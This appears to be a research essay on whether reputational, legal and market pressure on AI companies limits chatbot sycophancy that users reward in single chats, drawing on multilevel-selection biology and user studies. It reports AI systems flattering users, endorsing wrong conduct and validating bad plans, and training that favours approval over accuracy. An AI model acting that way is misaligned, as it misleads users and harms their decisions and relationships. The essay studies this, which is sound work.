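# Do Company Reputation and Regulation Hold Back AI Flattery That Users Reward?

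## How can a chat and a company both select an AI's behaviour?

Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating a user beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant. It is common in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which use a large language model to answer typed questions. Fortune (2026) reported on a study in the journal *Science* that tested 11 leading AI systems and found sycophancy in all of them, to varying degrees. Flattery can win a chatbot approval and repeat visits, but it can also damage the reputation of the company that sells the chatbot and lead to lawsuits and investigations. It is an open question whether these risks to the company are enough to limit the flattery that users reward.

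Suppose a user plans to put £40,000 of savings into a business that posts fresh bread to subscribers. Each loaf will sell for £5, cost £2.50 to bake and pack, and cost £3.50 to post. The user asks a chatbot for an opinion. It could call the idea inspired and praise the user's courage, or it could point out that the business would lose £1 on every loaf. A user already attached to the plan may well rate the praise higher that evening. But if the savings are lost and a newspaper or court quotes the exchange, the company behind the chatbot would want the reply to have pointed out the loss. ThePrint's *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* describes evidence of such flattery in data that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published from one million conversations. Claude flattered people or validated bad ideas in a significant share of the conversations where they sought personal guidance.

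### Terms

In the dictionary sense, a sycophant flatters a powerful person to get something from them. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, set this motive aside and treat sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output, because researchers can seldom observe intent directly. They reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours by whether a reply defers to the user's position (a claim or an opinion) or to the user as a person (abilities, character, feelings), and by whether it does so openly or through framing, omission and tone. In the bread example, a reply that calls the margins healthy defers openly to the user's position, and one that calls the user a born entrepreneur defers openly to the person. A reply that discusses logos and packaging but leaves out the postage defers to the position by omission.

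Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 researchers, 94.3% of whom agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. They disagreed widely about which behaviours count as sycophantic. Most recognised unwarranted praise as sycophantic, but softened feedback and a deferential tone drew ratings close to neutral. This matters for any account of punishment from outside, because a newspaper can mock open flattery far more easily than it can report that a reply left out a sentence about postage.

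A chatbot shows relationship-seeking behaviour when it presents itself as a friend or partner. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) say its features include humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of personal investment in the user. A chatbot can do all of this and still deliver the bad news about the bread, and it can endorse the plan without doing any of it. Of the 2,028 British adults in one of Kirk and colleagues' trials, 33% had turned to an AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly to general-purpose products such as ChatGPT rather than specialised companion apps.

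Engagement means how much and how often people use a product, measured for example by daily return rate or conversation length. It can rise because a chatbot is useful, pleasant, or hard to stop using.

### How a company makes, tests and replaces a chatbot

Developers first pretrain a neural network on a vast body of text, teaching it to predict what comes next. The resulting model can continue almost any text in almost any manner, flattering or blunt. Post-training narrows that range. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. Engineers first train the model on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to a prompt, reward signals score its responses, and engineers adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A reward signal may measure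 whether a response is correct, helpful or safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for its models, or whether users like it.

The weights on these signals can decide which response training favours. In an invented example, two signals score each response from 0 to 10. The accuracy signal gives praise of the bread plan 2 and criticism of it 8, while the user-approval signal gives them 9 and 5. If approval carries a share *w* of the total weight and accuracy carries the rest, the praise scores 2 + 7*w* and the criticism 8 − 3*w*. The two are equal at *w* = 0.6. Training favours the criticism when *w* is lower and the praise when it is higher, even though the signals themselves haven't changed.

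The company then tests the finished candidate. At OpenAI, staff run it on sets of questions in mathematics, coding and conversation, experienced model designers talk to it at length and report their impressions, and safety checks cover subjects such as suicide. If the candidate looks good, the company runs an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get different versions and the company compares their reactions. People at the company then decide whether to launch the candidate, and if they do, it replaces the previous version. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o within about a year of introducing it. A company can also reverse a replacement, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew a sycophantic update that users in its A/B test had liked.

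### Where single chats decide

Individual chats enter this sequence well before launch. Companies pay people to compare two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one, then turn these comparisons into a reward signal. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that where such labels reward affirmation, models learn to confuse sympathy for a user with endorsement of the user's beliefs. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from the public can also feed into the reward signal. During an A/B test, companies use such ratings again to judge a whole candidate model, along with users' votes between two replies shown side by side and data on how often users return.

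A rater or user typically judges the reply about the bread within minutes, months before the bakery's accounts could show which reply was right. Return rates cover a longer period, but they don't show whether users came back because the advice worked or because the praise felt good. Of the researchers Ye and colleagues surveyed, 88.7% agreed that training on human preferences is the primary cause of sycophancy, and 74.5% that users prefer sycophantic responses. These figures are informed opinion, which is weaker evidence than experiments on users.

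### Who judges the company

A business that buys a chatbot for its staff or customers judges the product over the length of a contract. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimated that business customers provide 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and contrasted this with revenue from consumers, who have no contract and stay out of habit. Business customers can also push for less restraint. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic was trying to loosen some safeguards on new models after customers complained about how often the models refused requests.

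Reporters and courts may start from a single exchange, but they hold the company responsible for it and may also want its internal records. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* lists questions to ask companies, including whether research on how sycophantic responses affect children appears in notes, correspondence or presentations. An A/B test that favoured a flattering model could therefore become evidence against the company that ran it.

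Regulators can shut a company out of a market. Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) quotes a prospectus in which SpaceX, the parent of the chatbot developer xAI, says that investigations might lead to the company losing access to certain markets. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that SpaceX listed reputational harm and litigation among the risks of the "Spicy Mode" of xAI's chatbot, Grok.

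Insurers and investors also judge AI companies. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In the same prospectus, the company warns that its dispute with the Pentagon could damage its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. These filings show that AI companies think they can lose reputation and market access. They concern imagery, catastrophe and military use, so they don't estimate how much a company loses through flattery.

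Investors must also be able to tell a trustworthy product from a merely popular one. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

### Selection and policing

Selection, in the biological sense, can happen without anyone intending the result. It requires variants, copies that inherit their differences, and a process by which some variants multiply more than others. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up these conditions with language models in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Twenty agents, running on the same model but with different written instructions, solved arithmetic problems for simulated money over 25 rounds. Bankrupt agents dropped out, and altered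 copies of successful agents' instructions took their place. In a market that fined wrong answers, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In a market that charged for each unit of text and ignored errors, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. No rule in that market penalised accuracy, but agents that wrote less also tended to get the sum wrong, so selection for brevity reduced accuracy too.

The agents in this experiment never learned how the market paid them, so they could not have planned their behaviour around it. Flattery could spread in the same way, as a by-product of something a company does reward, even if nobody at the company wants it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many users believe sycophancy is a deliberate business decision to keep people using the product, but selection can operate whether or not they are right.

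Conversation-level selection is any process that makes a behaviour more common because of how it fared in individual chats. This includes both adjusting one model during training and choosing between finished candidates. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) separates the two. It likens training a single model to the growth of a single organism, and compares evolution with the choices developers, consumers and regulators make about which models to use, ban or copy.

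Firm-level selection works among companies. They gain or lose customers, money or legal freedom because of how their products behave overall, and their models become more or less widely used as a result. Policing is a decision within one company, which as the larger unit suppresses cheating at the lower level. For example, it might block a variant that did best in its own user tests.

A made-up example shows the difference between firm-level selection and policing. Two companies each handle half of all chats. One company's chatbot flatters in 20% of its chats and the other's in 5%, so the overall rate is 12.5%. Under firm-level selection, customers move until the more honest company handles 70% of chats, and the overall rate falls to 9.5% although neither company has changed its model. Under policing, customers stay where they are and the more flattering company blocks its worst variants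 until it too reaches 5%, which brings the overall rate down to 5%.

A company may police flattery because it fears firm-level selection. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, describes how animals carry internal substitutes for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. A launch review would work similarly if it stopped a flattering model before any customer left or sued. But staff may also block flattery because they think it is wrong, so policing could continue for a time without any outside penalty.

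### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that single chats favour sycophantic and relationship-seeking variants of a model, but that these variants cause large enough losses for the companies deploying them that the variants are suppressed. This would happen either because companies police the variants or because companies that don't police them decline.

This explanation fails at the lower level, the chat, if users do not favour flattery. They might tire of praise, or come to value an honest reply that kept them from losing £40,000. Honest chatbots would then spread without help from reputation or law, and a fall in flattery would not be evidence that companies hold it back.

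Selection at the company level does not hold back flattery if flattery does the company little harm. This can happen even when flattery harms users, because customers may not notice it, the law may not cover it, or every rival may flatter just as much. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), which models natural selection in interacting populations of people and AI systems, gives the general condition that behaviour benefiting humans survives competition only if the lineage that practises it gains some advantage over lineages that do not. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* argues that the present market does not provide this advantage, because it rewards engagement and has no reliable way to recognise trustworthiness.

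No single work appears to state and test the whole hypothesis, and its parts come from separate literatures. On the user side, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants trusted a sycophantic model more, and warns that users' preference for such models may give developers a reason to keep the behaviour. On the company side, *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) presents an evolutionary game in which AI companies move towards true information when false information does more damage to their reputation. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) examines whether supply from companies and demand from users are likely to make sycophancy more common.

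*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) comes closest to a theory of both levels. It applies the Price equation, which splits evolutionary change into a part within groups and a part between them, to firms that employ AI agents. These agents are selected for predictive accuracy and profit rather than for the approval of the people who talk to them.

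## How do biologists analyse a conflict between levels of selection?

Biologists call an entity a cheat if it multiplies at the expense of the larger unit it belongs to. A cancer cell, for example, divides without restraint and takes resources from neighbouring cells, although this may kill the body they all live in. The Price equation measures both sides of such a conflict, selection within groups and selection between them. George Price published the equation in 1970, and Harré applied it to firms.

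### How a trait can spread in every group and still decline

Suppose two companies each run 1,000 variants of a chatbot. In one company 800 of them flatter users, and in the other 200 do. Each round, every variant leaves copies in proportion to its success. A variant's fitness, in biologists' terms, is the average number of copies it leaves. A variant that does not flatter starts with a fitness of 1. Flattery adds a bonus *b* because users like it, but it also hurts the whole company's reputation. Every variant in the company, including the honest ones, therefore loses fitness equal to *c* times *Z*, where *Z* is the fraction of the company's variants that flatter.

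Let *b* be 0.1 and *c* be 0.3. (Both are invented, and the size of *b* in real chats is a matter for experiments on users.) In the more flattering company the shared penalty is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which leaves flattering variants with a fitness of 0.86 and honest ones with 0.76. In the other company the penalty is only 0.06, and the fitnesses are 1.04 and 0.94. One round of copying gives these numbers:

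| | More flattering company | Less flattering company | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering variants before | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) |
| Flattering variants after | 688 of 840 (81.9%) | 208 of 960 (21.7%) | 896 of 1,800 (49.8%) |

Flattery became more common within both companies but fell overall, because the company with less of it now makes up more of the total. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

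### The two-level Price equation

Let *z* be 1 for a variant that flatters and 0 for one that does not, so that the average *z* in a company is its share *Z*. Let *w* be a variant's fitness and *W* the average fitness in its company. Then

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov(w, z)]

A bar marks an average over all variants, Δ is a change over one round, Cov is a covariance, and E is an average over companies. In words, mean fitness times the change in the trait equals the covariance between groups plus the average covariance within groups. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. One calculates it by multiplying each item's differences from the two averages, then averaging the products.

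The two companies in the example have average fitnesses of 0.84 and 0.96, each 0.06 away from the mean of 0.9. Their shares of flattery are each 0.3 away from the mean of 0.5, and the company with more flattery has the lower fitness. The between-company term is therefore −0.06 × 0.3 = −0.018. Inside each company, flattering variants are 0.1 fitter than honest ones, so the covariance is 0.1 × *Z*(1 − *Z*), which is +0.016 in both. The sum of the two terms is −0.002. Dividing by the mean fitness of 0.9 shows that flattery's share falls by 0.22 percentage points, as in the table. If *c* is 0.25 instead of 0.3, the between-company term shrinks to −0.0135, the sum becomes +0.0025, and flattery's share rises to 50.3%.

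The equation follows from the definition of an average. After a round of copying, each variant counts in proportion to its fitness, so the new average of *z* is the average of *wz* divided by mean fitness. Subtracting the old average and multiplying by mean fitness gives the covariance of fitness and flattery across all variants. The law of total covariance then splits this covariance into the between-group and within-group terms.

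This simple form makes two assumptions. The first is that the companies start at equal size, since otherwise the averages would have to be weighted by size. The second is that copying is faithful, meaning that copies of a flattering variant flatter and copies of an honest one do not. The full equation, which *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) derives step by step, allows for unfaithful copying by adding a transmission term for systematic differences between parents and offspring. If 1% of the honest variants' copies turned out flattering, the flattering share after one round would be 50.3% instead of 49.8%, a rise rather than a decline.

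The equation predicts nothing by itself, because it is true by definition of any two populations that can be linked as parents and offspring. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compare it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs exactly that information, and that the equation likewise defines what selection is. For flattery, the equation shows which quantities to look for, but their values have to come from evidence.

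Covariance also does not establish causation. In *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* (2015), Gardner describes a harmful gene that happens to be common among animals in good condition for other reasons, such as age or habitat. The gene spreads even though selection does not favour it. Similarly, a flattering chatbot could gain users because it is the cheapest or most capable, and its flattery would spread with it. Gardner sorts individuals into classes, such as age groups, so that members of the same class differ only in their genes, and measures selection within each class. The equivalent for chatbots would be to compare companies whose models have similar prices and capabilities.

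### How large must the penalty be?

In the example, a company's average fitness is 1 + (*b* − *c*)*Z*. The between-company term is therefore (*b* − *c*) times the variance of *Z* between companies, and the within-company term is *b* times the average variance within them. These two variances add up to the total variance, so flattery falls only if

c > b × (total variance ÷ variance between companies)

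With shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the total variance is 0.25 and the variance between companies is 0.09, so *c* must exceed 0.278 for flattery to decline. If *c* is below 0.1, the more flattering company does better than its rival. If *c* is between 0.1 and 0.278, that company does worse than its rival, but flattery still spreads. Seeing a flattering company lose customers to a more honest one would therefore not be enough to show that flattery is declining.

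If the companies are more alike, with shares of 0.55 and 0.45, the total variance is still 0.25, but the variance between companies drops to 0.0025, and *c* must exceed 10. The model does not allow a penalty that large, because fitness cannot go below zero, and the honest variants in the more flattering company reach zero when *c* is about 1.8. At that penalty, the two companies together would lose 85% of their variants in one round, while the share of flattery among the survivors would rise from 50% to about 64%. Selection among companies therefore has almost no power to reduce flattery when the companies are alike, however large the penalty.

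Biologists meet the same problem when groups form at random. If each group has *n* founders drawn from one population, the variance between groups is on average 1/*n* of the total, so the penalty must exceed *n* times the bonus. The companies at 55% and 45% differ about as much as random groups of 100 would. *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* examined cooperators that die helping their group. When every group started with the same proportion of cooperators, the Price equation gave a negative result and cooperation could not last. Cooperation could persist only when the mean starting size was below about 1.5, so that most groups consisted of a single type.

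Groups can also differ because their members are related, since family members resemble one another more than they resemble strangers. W. D. Hamilton's theory of kin selection explains altruism by relatives' tendency to carry the same genes. According to Gardner, kin selection and group selection are two ways of dividing the same covariance between trait and fitness. In the two-company example, the share of variance that lies between companies corresponds to relatedness, which is 0.36 for the dissimilar companies and 0.01 for the similar ones.

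Even when competition between companies reduces overall flattery, the decline can be temporary. If the companies at 80% and 20% continue under the same rules with *c* at 0.3, overall flattery falls for four rounds, to 49.2%. It then rises, passing its original level in the eighth round. By then the more flattering company has shrunk so much that it has little influence on the total, while flattery inside the more honest company has risen from 20% to 36%. The decline lasts only if something keeps creating honest groups or stops flattery from spreading inside them.

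### Hens selected by the cage

Animal breeders can arrange both conditions. A hen that shares a cage may lay more eggs by driving her cage-mates from the food or injuring them, so a breeder who picks the best individual layers may end up breeding aggressive birds. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, selected whole cages instead. He started in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns, housed each father's offspring together in a cage, and kept or rejected each family as a group. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* gives the cage size as nine birds.

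Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, with most of the improvement in survival coming by the third. Average survival over the year roughly doubled, from 169 to 348 days, while the daily laying rate rose by less than a third, from 52% to 68%. The number of eggs per hen housed therefore rose from 91 to 237 mostly because hens lived longer. Muir suggested that the selected birds might no longer need beak-trimming, which farmers use to limit injuries from pecking.

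The experiment shows that selection by group can work fast, but not how much worse selection by individual would have done, because Muir had no line selected hen by hen. He compared his birds with an unselected line in single-bird cages, where mortality was 9.1%. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes an experiment with Japanese quail that comes closer to the missing comparison. Breeders selected two lines for weight at six weeks while restricting access to the feeder. For one line they considered only a bird's genetic effect on its own weight, and for the other they also considered its effect on its companions. After 23 cycles of selection, the line selected for both effects had gained an average of 0.52 grams per hatch. The other line had gained nothing, and its deaths had increased by 0.32 per hatch. The margins of error were about half the size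 of these changes, so the direction of the changes is clearer than their size.

*The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* also reviews two older experiments that directly compared selecting groups with selecting individuals. Wade selected flour beetles for larger or smaller populations, and Goodnight selected the small plant *Arabidopsis* for leaf area. In both experiments, only group selection changed the trait. Wade had formed his groups at random, so group selection does not always require group members to be related.

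Muir's design was unusually favourable to selection between groups. According to *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups*, such selection is most effective when groups are small, their members are closely related and rarely move between groups, and no member of a failed group breeds elsewhere. Muir's cages came close to meeting all these conditions, and because he kept or rejected each family whole, a hen gained little by outdoing her cage-mates. Many biologists think such conditions are rare in nature.

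### Defective mitochondria in yeast and worms

Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, have their own DNA and multiply inside the cell. Some mutant mitochondrial DNA replicates faster than the normal kind but cannot support respiration. It becomes more common inside the cell, while the cell does worse in competition with other cells.

In 2002 biologists tested this conflict in baker's yeast, which can survive without respiration by fermenting sugar. They built strains that contained both normal and defective mitochondria, and grew them in populations of different sizes to vary the strength of selection between cells. In a large population, cells that respire well reliably outgrow the others, whereas in a small one chance has more influence on which cells leave descendants. The inability to respire evolved only in the small populations. The researchers also followed mitochondrial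 mutations that gave resistance to an antibiotic but lacked the defective DNA's replication advantage. These mutations did not tend to become more or less common at any population size, which suggests that the defective DNA spread through selection inside cells and not by chance alone.

Phillips, Coleman-Hulbert and colleagues (2015), in *Selfish Mitochondrial DNA Proliferates and Diversifies*, describe the yeast study as the first empirical evidence for this effect of population size. They ran a similar test in the roundworm *Caenorhabditis briggsae*, some strains of which naturally carry mitochondrial DNA with a piece missing. This damaged DNA has a transmission advantage of only about 1% per generation. The researchers kept 120 lineages, from six natural strains, at population sizes of 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 for up to 50 generations. When a single worm founds each generation, worms hardly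 compete, and selection inside the worm is almost unopposed. The damaged DNA reached high levels more readily in small populations and became less common in some of the populations of 1,000. New damaged types appeared almost exclusively in the small populations.

These results support the prediction that a cheat spreads when selection on the larger unit weakens. They also show that a very small advantage is enough for it to spread when nothing opposes it. But the large populations had thousands of competing cells or worms. With only a handful of competing companies, chance could have more influence on which survive.

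### How organisms suppress cheats

A honeybee worker cannot mate, but she can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. If many workers did so, the colony would lose labour. Most worker-laid eggs disappear quickly because other workers eat them, which biologists call worker policing. Relatedness helps to explain this behaviour. A worker shares on average half of her genes with her own son, a quarter with a son of the queen, and an eighth with the son of a half-sister. Most workers in the hive are half-sisters because the queen mates with many males. A worker therefore helps to pass on more of her genes if she removes her half-sisters' eggs and raises the queen's sons, so policing can evolve even though the bees that do it would gain by laying eggs of their own.

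Animals also limit cheating by starting life as a single fertilised egg. This bottleneck makes all the cells of a young body genetically almost identical, so nearly all the genetic variation lies between bodies. In the formula for random groups, this is the case *n* = 1, where any penalty larger than the bonus is enough. A mutant cell can still arise later and multiply, but it normally dies with the body unless it gets into the eggs or sperm. The same principle applies to mitochondria. In the simulations of *Optimal Organelle Inheritance Strategies Under Different Changing Environments and Mutational Pressures*, selfish mutants spread and sharply reduced fitness when cells carried many copies of mitochondrial DNA. When cells carried few copies, chance distributed the mutants unevenly among them, and selection between cells could offset the mutants' advantage.

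Most animals inherit mitochondria only from the mother, which prevents two parents' mitochondria from competing in the same offspring. Yeast inherits mitochondria from both parents. In *Rapid evolution of cheating mitochondrial genomes in small yeast populations* (2013), researchers forced yeast to mate with outsiders, and cheating mitochondria evolved even though repeated reductions in population size had limited the supply of new mutations.

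Bodies have several internal defences against cancer. Some genes stop a cell with damaged DNA from dividing or cause it to destroy itself. Most body cells can divide only a limited number of times, and the immune system kills some abnormal cells that get past the other controls. A cancer usually has to disable several of these defences before it can spread.

In the two-company example, policing reduces the bonus *b* inside each company. If the similar companies, at 55% and 45%, block flattering variants often enough to remove the whole bonus, the within-company term is zero and any penalty on the company makes flattery fall. If they remove only 90% of the bonus, *b* is still 0.01 and the penalty *c* must exceed 1. With a penalty that large, the more flattering company would lose more than half its variants in one round. Policing among similar companies therefore has to be almost complete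 before outside pressure can reduce flattery. Gardner's 2015 paper reaches a similar conclusion for organisms, that groups will appear designed to maximise their own fitness only if some mechanism almost completely abolishes selection within them.

### Why suppression is never complete

Policing takes effort, and its benefits shrink as cheats become rarer. A bee that inspects eggs is not collecting food, and an immune system that attacks too readily harms healthy tissue. Natural selection therefore tends not to remove every cheat. It also does little to prevent damage late in life. A cancer that kills an animal after it has raised its young hardly affects how many descendants it leaves, so defences against cancer can weaken with age.

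Cheats also evolve. A tumour passes through many cell generations in the lifetime of one animal, and cells that evade the animal's defences leave more descendants. Most of these lineages die with their host, but *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes transmissible cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and marine bivalves that pass from one animal to another. These cancers have become independent lineages and go on evolving long after the animals they began in have died. Similarly, a lineage of Cape honeybee workers in South Africa enters the hives of another subspecies and lays eggs that the hosts fail to remove, and the invaded colonies often collapse.

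A cheat can also persist because the two levels of selection balance. Gitschlag, Tate and Patel (2020), in *Nutrient status shapes selfish mitochondrial genome dynamics across different levels of selection*, measured each level separately in the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. They isolated selection inside worms by following 30 family lines that did not compete with one another. The defective mitochondrial DNA was on average more common in adult offspring than in their parents, though it gained less where it was already common. They isolated selection between worms by keeping carriers and normal worms on the same plates for ten generations. Carriers declined in all eight populations. In populations made up only of carriers, the defective DNA stayed at about 60% of the total. The researchers propose that the cheat persists without taking over because its advantage inside worms offsets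 its disadvantage between them.

Food supply shifted this balance. Worms on a restricted diet carried less of the defective DNA than worms with plenty of food. Scarcity also strengthened selection against carriers, but only in worms that lacked a gene for coping with stress. That gene helped worms survive hunger, and so it also helped them tolerate the defective DNA. A rich company might likewise withstand a loss of customers that would force a poorer one to change its product.

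The mathematician Daniel Cooney has shown that stronger competition between groups does not always produce the mix of members that is best for the groups. In his models, cheats spread within groups, while groups with higher average payoffs copy themselves more often. If a group does best when all its members cooperate, strong enough competition between groups brings the population close to full cooperation. But some groups do best with a mixture, such as three cooperators to every cheat, and then the population settles at fewer cooperators than would be best for the groups, however strong the competition is. This happens because the cheats in an ideal mixture multiply and spoil it, and only a group without cheats can keep its composition. In the long run, the average payoff cannot exceed that of a group made up entirely of cooperators.

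This result may be relevant to chatbots because a company might not do best with a model that never flatters. A little unwarranted praise could attract more customers than it drives away. If so, and if companies behaved like the groups in Cooney's models, competition among them would leave more flattery than is best even for the companies.

### Counting variants and counting companies

So far the example has counted variants, and companies have mattered only because they affect how many copies a variant leaves. The biologists John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler distinguished this kind of process, multilevel selection 1, from multilevel selection 2, in which the groups themselves are counted. The philosopher Samir Okasha later developed the distinction. In multilevel selection 1, competition between groups changes the frequency of different types of individual, and a group's fitness is the average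 number of offspring its members have. In multilevel selection 2, competition between groups changes the frequency of different types of group, and a group's fitness is the number of new groups it produces.

The two counts can move in opposite directions. Suppose there are ten companies of equal size, and five of them sell flattering chatbots. Three of the flattering companies go bankrupt, and the other two take over their users and grow until they handle 60% of all chats. The share of companies that flatter falls from 50% to 29%, while the share of chats with a flattering company rises from 50% to 60%. A regulator who counted companies would conclude that flattery had declined, although users would encounter more of it.

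The choice between the two senses also affects how researchers measure selection. *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model*, which studies the evolution of altruism in simulated colonies, traces them to different applications of the Price equation. For the first sense, the researchers split selection on individuals into selection within colonies and selection among colonies. Selection within colonies tended to work against altruism, so altruists could spread only if colonies with more of them did better.

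Gardner (2015) argues that the distinction is unnecessary, because a group's reproductive success, including the number of new groups it founds, can be divided into contributions from each member. But he also finds cases where whole groups can't be meaningfully compared. An insect colony contains queens, workers and males, whose offspring have different value for future generations, so counting them equally would be misleading. A company that sells a coding tool to businesses and a companion chatbot to consumers poses a similar difficulty, since flattery may affect the two products very differently. AI companies may not meet the theory's conditions at all, but the share of chats that contain flattery is the quantity closest to what users experience, and it corresponds to counting variants.

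## Do flattery, agreement and attachment win a single conversation?

The two-company example assumed that users like flattery, so it gave a flattering variant a bonus of 0.1. In experiments published in 2025 and 2026, people preferred a chatbot that took their side to one that criticised them. But they did not seem to want more flattery than ordinary chatbots already give, and some forms of it put them off.

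### Taking the user's side

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a study published in *Science*, found sycophancy in 11 leading AI systems. Myra Cheng and colleagues gave the systems 11,587 questions and statements about personal conduct and counted how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the systems affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The material included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Forum members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the AI systems sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

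The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either affirmed their actions or did not. The affirming chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial systems do.

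Participants rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the affirming model's competence and integrity 6% to 9% more and said they were 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. In the live chats, the difference in willingness to return was about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. The same chats left people 25% more convinced they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

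Many participants did not notice the bias. They often described the affirming model as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it had only echoed their own view. A user who mistakes agreement for impartial judgement has no reason to rate the model lower. Friendliness does not explain the ratings. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, some participants read replies in a warm, human style and others read neutral, machine-like ones. The style made no significant difference to how they rated the replies' quality or to their willingness to return.

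However, the chatbot that scored lower in these comparisons disapproved of what the user had done. People may dislike criticism, so a neutral chatbot might have scored as well as the affirming one. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version, partly because participants often took neutral replies as implicit approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, asked 500 people to describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one affirming, one neutral and one that challenged the user's reasoning. For the neutral chatbot, an AI model wrote each reply and a second pass removed any validating language. All three chatbots had the same instructions on tone. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the affirming chatbot,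 compared with the third expected by chance.

People who chose the most flattering chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to praise its objectivity, so some users can tell the difference and value objectivity. Almost half of the participants preferred one of the less flattering chatbots.

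The preference also lasted beyond one conversation. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned some participants to one of the three chatbots for 12 conversations and gave the rest no chatbot. They chose topics where approval could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. People with the affirming chatbot consistently found the conversations more helpful than people with the neutral one did. They also felt better understood, and this feeling grew faster over the three weeks than it did in the neutral group. They ended up slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale versus 5.70 in the neutral group.

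### More flattery than the default

These comparisons show that people prefer agreement to no agreement. But a company deciding whether to make its chatbot more flattering needs to know whether users would prefer the new version to the current one.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann tested this with 1,510 Americans and 30 decision tasks, such as dividing savings between a safe account and a fund, estimating a tax bill or sharing money with a stranger. Each participant did ten of the tasks. For each task, they said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot for a few minutes. Some conversations were with a default chatbot, about as sycophantic as other leading models. In others, the chatbot was also instructed to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide".

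The instruction raised the average share of the chatbot's points that supported the participant's leaning from 62% to 77%. But users did not reward the change. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. Participants also said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task, after being told that the answer would count for a randomly chosen 1% of people. About 65% said yes overall, and the extra sycophancy reduced this by 1.5 percentage points.

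That last effect could be due to chance, but the experiment measured it fairly precisely because it covered about 10,000 conversations. The margin of error runs from a loss of about 3 percentage points to practically no change, so a hidden preference for more flattery is unlikely. Using a newer model made a larger difference. Participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again after talking to GPT-5.2 than after talking to the older GPT-4o.

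The tasks may help explain why. Many of them paid a bonus for good decisions, so a chatbot that only backed participants' first idea could cost them money. The default chatbot reduced errors in tasks that had a correct answer. On average, it also moved people away from their initial leaning, even though it mostly argued for that leaning, apparently because it raised points they had overlooked. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have a stronger effect where a person's identity or pride is at stake. Cheng and colleagues studied that kind of situation, a quarrel in which the user might be to blame.

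In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. A critical version put accuracy ahead of agreement, a default version had no special instructions, and two exaggerated versions were sycophantic, one mildly and the other strongly enough to agree with the user even at the expense of the facts. The researchers first tested how well each version held to the truth when a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer. Final accuracy was 82% for the critical version, 60% for the default, 45% for the mildly sycophantic version and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one.

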